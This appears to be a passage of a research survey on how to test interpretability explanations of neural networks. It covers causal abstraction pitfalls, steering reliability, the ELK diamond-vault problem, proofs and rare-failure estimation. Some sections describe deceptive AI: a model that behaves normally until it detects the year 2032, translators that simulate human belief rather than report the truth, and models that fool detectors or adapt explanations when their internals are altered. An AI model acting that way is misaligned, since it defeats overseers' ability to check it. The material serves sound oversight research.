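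*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a match under corresponding interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. Constructive causal abstraction, a stronger form, therefore requires a separate block of the network for each variable.

An ordinary interchange intervention also leaves most of the network unchanged, so an explanation can pass even if it omits something important. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test because the researcher also replaces everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant. In the adding network, the researcher could take the inner sum for 1, 2, 3 from a run on 0, 3, 8, because 0 + 3 is also 3. The value of c could come from another run where c is 3, and everything else from runs on random inputs. If the explanation is complete, the network should still output 6.

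### When the map does the computing

A rotation can do very little computing by itself, but a flexible non-linear map can do a lot. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can make the test meaningless. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. One can list all the possible inputs, as one can with strings of text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
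3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it if all five conditions hold, the map can be any invertible function at each layer, and interventions use only values that arise from actual inputs.

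As a rough illustration, suppose the adding network has memorised its answers and has no inner sum. Every input still has its own activation, so a flexible map can label the activation for 1, 2, 3 with an inner sum of 3. When the researcher changes that label to 9, the map can convert the new label into an activation that makes the network output 12. The network passes the test even though the map did all the addition.

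The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second almost always holds in a transformer with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

They then tested whether researchers could find such maps in practice. They trained small networks on the task with two pairs of objects and compared rotations with invertible non-linear maps. The score for the two comparisons fell substantially in the third layer with rotations, as if the network no longer stored them there in a simple form, but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

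The result was even clearer in language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" after a sentence introducing Juana and Kristi. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models of every size tested. They also matched it, though less well, to fully trained models with 31 and 70 million weights, which never learned the task. The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored close to 100% throughout training.

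An algorithm that copied the first object was harder to match. It stayed at about 50% even with non-linear maps, apparently because those maps weren't flexible enough. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but researchers may be unable to find it.

### Many explanations for one network

A second problem is that several explanations of the same network can pass the test, even when the network is tiny. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two algorithms for this are "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

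The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could search it thoroughly. They first tested just two algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in the network with a perfect interchange score, including at least one for each algorithm. They then started from the network and found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each subnetwork's units could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

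Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers increased the width of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation when the researchers started from algorithms, and none did when they started from subnetworks. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four gates did not clearly reduce it further.

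These counts overstate the disagreement about what the network computes, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. The counts also come from toy networks. The researchers found 3,209 valid subnetworks in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but nobody has made a comparable count for a language model or a game-playing agent.

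Having several explanations isn't always a problem. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics are based on different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict an agent's behavior can use any explanation that keeps working on new inputs. The choice matters more for oversight, since the explanations may give different predictions in rare situations.

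### Without a familiar concept

Both problems are worst when the interpreter has no familiar concept to start from. If the hypothesis is that an agent tracks whether it has the key, the game's program determines when the variable should be 1 or 0, and the interpreter only has to find where the network stores it. With an unfamiliar code, the interpreter has to choose the variable, its values and the map together, so there are many more ways to get a perfect score by accident. The interpreter also can't reject an explanation as absurd without knowing what a sensible one would look like.

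Pierucci and colleagues suggest that an experimental procedure can serve as a name for a structure nobody understands. This works well if different procedures lead to the same structure. But if thousands of maps pass the same test, the name may not refer to any particular structure.

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the Pythia experiments, scores from rotations followed the largest model's actual performance much more closely than scores from non-linear maps did, and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively reassuring but can't justify it formally. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

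Geiger and colleagues use a circuit for the two-pair task to show why the choice of map matters. The circuit computes the first comparison and the final answer, but never the second comparison by itself. A map can still recover the second comparison, because it follows from the other two values. But a researcher who wants to change the first comparison without changing the second has to rewire the step that computes the answer. It is doubtful whether the circuit really contains the second comparison.

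Allowing only rotations could also miss structure that the model really has. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as an order of magnitude, which no rotation can separate. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but an agent with a recurrent memory might well contain one.

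Another response is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names used for testing differed from those used for training. An ordinary test set would not have revealed this problem. Requiring the map to work on new kinds of input is probably the most useful test for an unfamiliar code, because it doesn't depend on knowing how the network stores information.

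Preferring simpler accounts helps too, but there is no agreed way to trade simplicity against accuracy. As training went on, Sutter and colleagues could reach a perfect score with simpler and simpler maps, so the complexity required may indicate what a network has learned. In the XOR experiments, however, preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them down to one. Méloux and colleagues doubt that an account should be rejected because it has one more unit than an entirely different account.

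More varied data may also narrow the choice, as training on several gates did. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves a similar result about the hidden factors that generate data. If classes of examples differ in enough ways, comparing them can recover the factors without assuming that the factors are linear. For example, sharks and turtles both live in the ocean, but only turtles have shells, so comparing them helps separate "shell" from "ocean". However, the theorem is about the factors that generate the data, and a network need not represent them separately.

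### Joining unrelated directions

Even a rotation can produce a convincing but false result. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man (−1) or a woman (+1). No later part of the model uses this neuron. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

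Suppose the number direction has the value −0.5 for a singular subject, and any positive value produces a plural verb. A sentence about one man has the state (−1, −0.5), and a sentence about one woman has (1, −0.5). Copying only the gender value from the second sentence to the first has no effect, because the rest of the model doesn't use it. Copying only the number value has no effect either, because both sentences have the same one.

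Swapping the value along the direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), changes the first sentence's state to (0, 0.5), and the model produces a plural verb. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the model uses a subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

*Parasite Features* reports a real case of this in Pythia-1B. The researchers used a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates, which is slightly more flexible than the usual method. They also prove that rotations alone can produce such results under stricter conditions.

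The gender result is absurd to anyone who knows English, but a second case is more worrying because the explanation is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B can add two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. One hypothesis, from a published benchmark, is that it stores whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the stored value for 27 + 64 with the value for 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this change reliably, but the slightly more flexible map could.

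The model seems to do its arithmetic without using the structure shown in the map. When the researchers removed the two dimensions, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. They could also use the same carry information to change answers by amounts other than ten, changes that are unrelated to carrying. The small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

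According to *Parasite Features*, Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a closely related "interpretability illusion". It arises from combining two directions, one that differs between inputs but doesn't affect the output, and a dormant one that could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation isn't necessarily wrong just because it uses a direction that later layers ignore. Wu's group also argued, according to Méloux and colleagues, that such an explanation can still be useful for prediction and control. That may be enough to steer a model, but not to understand how it normally reaches its answers.

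### States the network never visits

Patching can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. For example, the key-and-door agent's state is (0.71, 0.71) when it has the key and the door is shut. Copying in unit 2 from a run with neither the key nor an open door changes the state to (0.71, 0), which decodes as half a key and minus half an open door. How the agent acts from there is poor evidence about its normal behaviour.

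Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that swapping coordinates between natural states will eventually produce unnatural ones unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the coordinates. They also found that three common methods shift states away from natural ones in practice: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search.

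Their worked example shows how patching can mislead. A small network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or second unit, and class-B inputs activate none. When the researchers added the average difference between the classes to one class-B state, the sum rose to 0.5, so the network chose A, as predicted. But the whole 0.5 came from the third unit, which no natural input activates, so the patch worked through a pathway the network never normally uses.

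In an extended version of this network, the same patch looked successful in some contexts but led to a third class, C, in others. Testing every context is impossible in a real model, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far a patch moves the state from its natural range.

Some unnatural states are harmless. For example, if later layers depend only on whether a value is positive or negative, a patch can create an unusual combination of values without affecting anything that follows. Whether an unnatural state matters depends on the claim being tested, since one that doesn't affect the output may still affect the layers in between.

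Researchers can also train the alignment to keep patched states close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for the distance between each patched state and the average natural state with the same variable values. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the deviation without lowering the interchange score. On artificial data, alignments trained with a version of this penalty transferred better to new classes. The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

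*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, automatically flags unusual internal states. It measures each state's distance from the average, scaled by how much the activations normally vary, and by default flags any distance above 2. But an ordinary state made up of 100 independent numbers would typically be about 10 (√100) away from the average, so it makes sense to set the threshold using distances measured in ordinary runs.

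### General damage and unreliable steering

Ablation can lower performance just by damaging the network, as removing random directions from BERT did. How the agent fails is often more informative than how much its performance drops. If a direction represents the key, removing that direction should make the agent behave as if it had no key, for example by going to look for one. If the agent just plays badly, the ablation has probably damaged something more general.

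Conversely, steering may work on average but fail in many individual cases. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied this in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that showed a behaviour and answers that didn't. Earlier tests had found that such vectors could have little effect on some examples and the opposite of the intended effect on others.

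Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. Researchers can check both before they steer. Braun concluded that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

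Successfully steering a model along one direction doesn't show that only that direction works. Braun used seven types of prompt to create vectors for the same behaviour, and the vectors worked about equally well despite pointing in clearly different directions. Very strong steering can also make a model's text worse, so a large change in behaviour may be partly due to this damage.

### Controls

An interpreter can use the following controls without knowing what a structure stands for:

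| Possible error | Control |
|---|---|
| The map does the computing | Fit the same kind of map to a copy with random weights, and test it on inputs with new contents, such as unseen names |
| Several explanations pass | Find inputs for which they predict different outputs, as with 4, 5, 7 |
| A patch joins unrelated directions | Patch each direction alone, and check whether removing them affects ordinary performance |
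| The patched state never occurs naturally | Compare it with states from ordinary runs, and look for units that are active only after the patch |
| Ablation causes general damage | Remove the same number of random directions, and test unrelated tasks |
| Steering works only on average | Report how many examples moved the wrong way, and try several strengths, the reverse direction and random directions of the same length |

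## Judging an explanation that no one can recognise as right

Most ways of checking an explanation rely at some point on a person who knows the right answer. A chess player can look at positions where a "king safety" direction is active and see whether the label fits. Nobody can do this for an unfamiliar concept. This check can also fail for a familiar concept if the agent has information about the situation that the person lacks.

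### A diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault's doors and devices to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes recent camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good to them.

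Some of those plans might let a thief take the diamond and put up a screen that shows the camera a picture of it. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor has to represent the screen somehow, and in that sense it contains information about the theft. One could try to extract this information by training a translator that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers only for plans they can follow, so the translator would be trained on those plans in the hope that it also answers correctly about the others. Researchers train activation oracles in much the same way.

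Training could produce either of two kinds of translator. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into concepts people use. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

| Plan | Where the diamond ends up | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
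|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | In the vault | Diamond | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| Thief takes it in full view | Gone | No diamond | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Thief takes it behind a screen | Gone | Diamond | "Gone" | "Still there" |

People can reliably label only the first two kinds of plan, and the translators give identical answers about those, so both fit the training data equally well. If people mislabel a few plans of the third kind, the human simulator fits the data better, because it makes the same mistakes.

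Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding the direct translator "ontology identification", where an ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to model the world. The task gets harder the less the predictor's concepts resemble ours, because a direct translation has to be more complicated, while simulating a person's beliefs still takes only a model of people. If training favours simple solutions, it may therefore produce a human simulator in the cases where people most need a translation.

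### Remedies on paper

The Center tests each proposed remedy by looking for a coherent imaginary world, however unlikely, in which it would fail. Christiano and colleagues first considered better labels. Someone could operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera, and then label the result. These labels would catch a translator that imitates an ordinary viewer. But the translator might instead imitate a very careful viewer who checks for every trick a human operator could think of. It would get all the labels right and still miss tricks that only the AI system could devise. If people had AI assistants, the translator could imitate a viewer with the same help, and it would still miss anything the predictor knows that the assisted people can't work out with the computing power available.

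In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for other ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexample that defeats them. The table gives some of the main ones.

| Proposed requirement for the translator | Why a human simulator could still win |
|---|---|
| Its answers should vary with the predictor's state, even when the video is the same | It can use the state as a source of random numbers and choose any story that fits the video |
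| Its answers should help a second AI system, for example to guess the predictor's activations | It can encode the information in details people can't check, such as events on the far side of the Moon |
| Its answers should change little when the activations change little | The predictor may store facts like sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning, so honest answers would jump too |
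| It should read only a few of the predictor's activations | Working out what a person would believe may take fewer activations than working out the truth |
| It should develop in small steps alongside a growing predictor | The predictor may acquire a new way of predicting, for which simulating people is again easier than translating |

In another proposal, researchers would intervene by making the smallest change to the predictor's activations that flips the translator's answer to one question. They would then rerun the predictor and check whether the other answers still make sense together. A human simulator could pass this test by checking one fixed part of the activations for alterations. It would treat any alteration there as a message, such as "suppose the diamond were gone", and answer as a person would under that assumption. The smallest change that flips the answer would then change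 the message and leave the predictor's own representation of the diamond intact.

None of these counterexamples comes from a trained network. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that such situations may never come up in practice, and some counterexamples need strong assumptions about what is easy to compute. Still, the counterexamples show that a translator that succeeds on questions people can answer won't necessarily answer the rest honestly. The Center suspects that better data alone can't solve the problem, and that training will also have to depend on the model's internal structure.

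### Predicting activations from a description

Researchers can record the activations in every situation, so they can check any prediction about them, even though nobody can check the translator's answer about a hidden theft. In simulation scoring, a language model receives a description of a feature and predicts how active the feature will be at each token of a text. The score is usually the correlation between these predictions and the recorded values.

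The research group EleutherAI asked whether such predictions could replace part of a network. It applied a sparse autoencoder to one layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B. The autoencoder had about 131,000 features, of which around 50 were active at a time. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, read the descriptions of the features and judged which were active on the last token of a text. With the better of two sets of descriptions, it correctly identified 42% of the active features and about 90% of the inactive ones.

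A 90% success rate on inactive features is much too low when nearly all features are inactive. Across the whole dictionary, it would produce about 13,000 false alarms for every 21 active features found, so only about one in 600 of the features that Llama called active would really be active. EleutherAI estimates that the rate for inactive features would have to be at least 99.9%. Llama also had trouble predicting how strong a feature was. Even among active features, the correlation between its predictions and their true strength was at most 0.21. In preliminary tests, replacing the autoencoder's whole encoder with predictions from descriptions almost completely destroyed Gemma's performance.

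Stronger simulators may do better, but switching to a Llama model with 70 billion weights raised the share of active features recognised to only 44%. Telling the smaller model how well each description had done in earlier tests raised it to 57–58%. The descriptions seem to be a large part of the problem.

This test also works for explanations that aren't in words. If a feature tracks a distinction that has no name, the explanation could be a small program that predicts the feature's activity from the input, and researchers could score the program without understanding it. A high score would show that they had identified when the feature is active, but not what it stands for. For example, in the vault, a feature for "a viewer would notice something wrong" and one for "someone has tampered with the camera" might be active in all the same test videos.

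### Planting the answer

Researchers can also test an interpretation method on networks whose mechanism they already know. Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test on artificial activations whose true directions they knew, and found that sparse autoencoders can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of those directions. On a real network, they would have had only the reconstruction score.

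However, a planted mechanism may be unlike anything training would produce. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny networks, with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. In one task, the network reads ten numbers and must give the position of the second largest. Researchers designed a 22-unit network by hand that does this with 99% accuracy. It computes ten maxima, each leaving out a different number. When the largest number is left out, the maximum is the second largest.

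A trained network with 16 units is 95.3% accurate. Some of its units also compute maxima that leave a number out, but the researchers couldn't match most of its units to those in the hand-built network. A method that interprets the hand-built network perfectly might fail on the trained one, even though both do the same task.

Planted tests are also biased towards familiar concepts, because someone has to specify the mechanism. Researchers could plant an arbitrary rule that no person would find meaningful, such as a random division of the inputs into two groups, and see whether a method finds it. But a random rule is not an unnamed distinction in Pierucci and colleagues' sense, because it does not track any regularity.

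Some entrants in the Center's contest suggested training the translator in simulated worlds, where a program can always determine where the diamond is. The Center objects that building enough realistic simulations would be very hard, and that a translator honest in simulation may not be honest in the real world.

### Explaining every input

A proof can cover every possible input, and the better someone understands a network, the shorter the proof can be. The simplest case in AlgZoo is to find the second largest of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, which arrive one after the other. The Center gives the weights of a two-unit network that always succeeds:

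1. After the first number, the units hold max(x₀, 0) and max(−x₀, 0). The first minus the second is x₀.
2. After the second number, they hold max(x₁ − x₀, 0) and max(x₀ − x₁, 0).
3. The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀. The score for the second position is x₀ − x₁.
4. The network therefore chooses the first position exactly when x₀ is smaller.

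The trained version has the same layout and ten weights, but they are less tidy. Its answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions, checking whether a₀ or a₁ is larger is enough to prove that the network is always right there. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal, and they match to about one part in 2,000. The remaining mismatch implies an error on about one in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured rate.

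The Center uses "surprise accounting" to decide whether such an explanation is complete. Every check that could have failed adds bits to a total, and it adds more the less likely it was to succeed by chance. Here the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the comparisons in four regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for 22, for a total of 40. Anything about the network's accuracy that the explanation leaves surprising would add more. An explanation counts as full understanding if its total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. The Center thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard. This criterion is attractive for an unfamiliar code because nobody has to find the explanation meaningful.

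The difficulty grows quickly with size:

| Numbers to compare | Units | Weights | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | nearly 100% | Complete |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impossible because their number grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-weight network, the researchers used approximate symmetries to shorten the work. In the 432-weight network, they worked out roughly what five units do. One, for example, holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, or zero if all of those numbers are negative. Most of the other 11 units have many more connections, and the errors from ignoring small weights matter more as the units become more complex.

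The researchers couldn't use this partial account to estimate the network's accuracy as well as they could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. The Center would consider an estimate that good a major breakthrough. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still described the goal as "surprisingly difficult". The standard is demanding, and a partial account can still be useful to someone who only wants to know what one unit tracks. But the difficulty of meeting it makes a complete explanation of a large agent look very distant.

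### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose an interpreter tests an explanation in 300 random situations and the explanation never fails. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the interpreter can therefore say only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

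Even that limit applies only to situations like the ones tested. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests on ordinary inputs might never trigger the change, however many were run, but examining the model's internals might reveal the mechanism.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains how knowing a model's structure could make it possible to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe with fewer samples. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but measuring the three conditions separately takes only about three million. The shortcut works only if the explanation that the conditions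 are independent is right. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated what networks do on average without running them at all. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Start with the distribution of the inputs, in this case independent numbers from a bell curve.
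2. Summarise the distribution by its cumulants, which include the averages, the covariances and higher-order numbers that measure how far it departs from a bell curve.
3. For each layer, calculate from the weights how these numbers change, and drop those above a chosen order.
4. Read the average output from the result for the last layer.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did especially well on rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would almost always have included no such events. With eight hidden layers, though, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling.

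All these networks had random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the method drops most of those. The researchers hope to add a kind of advice, updated at each training step, that identifies which to keep. For now, the public contest that the Center runs with AIcrowd to improve the method also uses random networks. AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks "remarkably hard".

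### When an AI system does the interpreting

The Center doesn't expect people to understand the explanations its methods would need. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard to understand. People would give it to an algorithm that uses it to estimate, for example, how often the network causes a catastrophe. They would judge the explanation by the accuracy of such estimates in cases where they can measure the answer.

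The algorithm wouldn't necessarily check that the explanation was true. The Center argues that this is acceptable if another algorithm builds the explanation while the model trains and the estimates are provably accurate on average over training runs. That would be a guarantee about the procedure, so the estimates for a particular model could still be inaccurate.

The estimate would also cover only what some detector flags as a catastrophe. The Center acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, just as the thief's screen fools the camera. An accurate estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm would then not help.

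Kim and colleagues suggest using "open-model surgery" to question a model that might be deceptive. Researchers alter the model's internal state while it explains its own behaviour, and look for contradictions between its explanation and the effects they observe. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanation consistent with changes it didn't choose. The Center's counterexample to interventions is a reason for caution, since a model that can detect an alteration might adapt its explanation.

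Agreement among several AI interpreters is also less reassuring the more their errors overlap. Suppose two of them each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong in only 1.2% of cases (0.01/0.82). If they always make the same errors, their agreement adds nothing, because they are still wrong 10% of the time.

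Interpreters that learned from similar human labels are likely to make the same errors. Contest entrants suggested training many translators and choosing those that agree, but the Center points out that this helps only if some of them are direct translators. If training favours human simulators, most of the translators will be simulators. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods use different data and make different assumptions, as a language autoencoder and a search of the training data do. Researchers used those two methods together to explain why Claude sometimes replied in Russian.

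### What each check supports

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that researchers often draw stronger conclusions than their evidence allows. An intervention, for example, can show that a component matters without showing what it does.

Suppose an interpreter thinks that a certain direction in the vault predictor's activations represents camera tampering. The checks support different claims, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

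1. If several methods trained on similar labels agree, the finding probably doesn't depend on the quirks of one method. All of them may still be detecting what a viewer would notice.
2. If the method finds planted mechanisms, it works on networks like those in the test. This makes its findings about the predictor more credible but doesn't confirm any of them.
3. If the description predicts the direction's activity on new inputs, the interpreter can say when the direction is active, with an error rate that depends on the number and variety of the tests.
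4. If interventions have the predicted effects and pass the controls, the interpreter can say that the predictor uses the direction, and how.
5. If a sample-free estimate is accurate wherever researchers can check it, they can use it to estimate how often a precisely defined failure occurs, including failures too rare to sample. This holds only as far as the assumptions about the network's structure are right.
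6. If there is a proof, the property holds for every input the proof covers. But someone has to define the property mathematically first, and nobody knows how to define "the diamond is in the vault" in terms of the predictor's activations.
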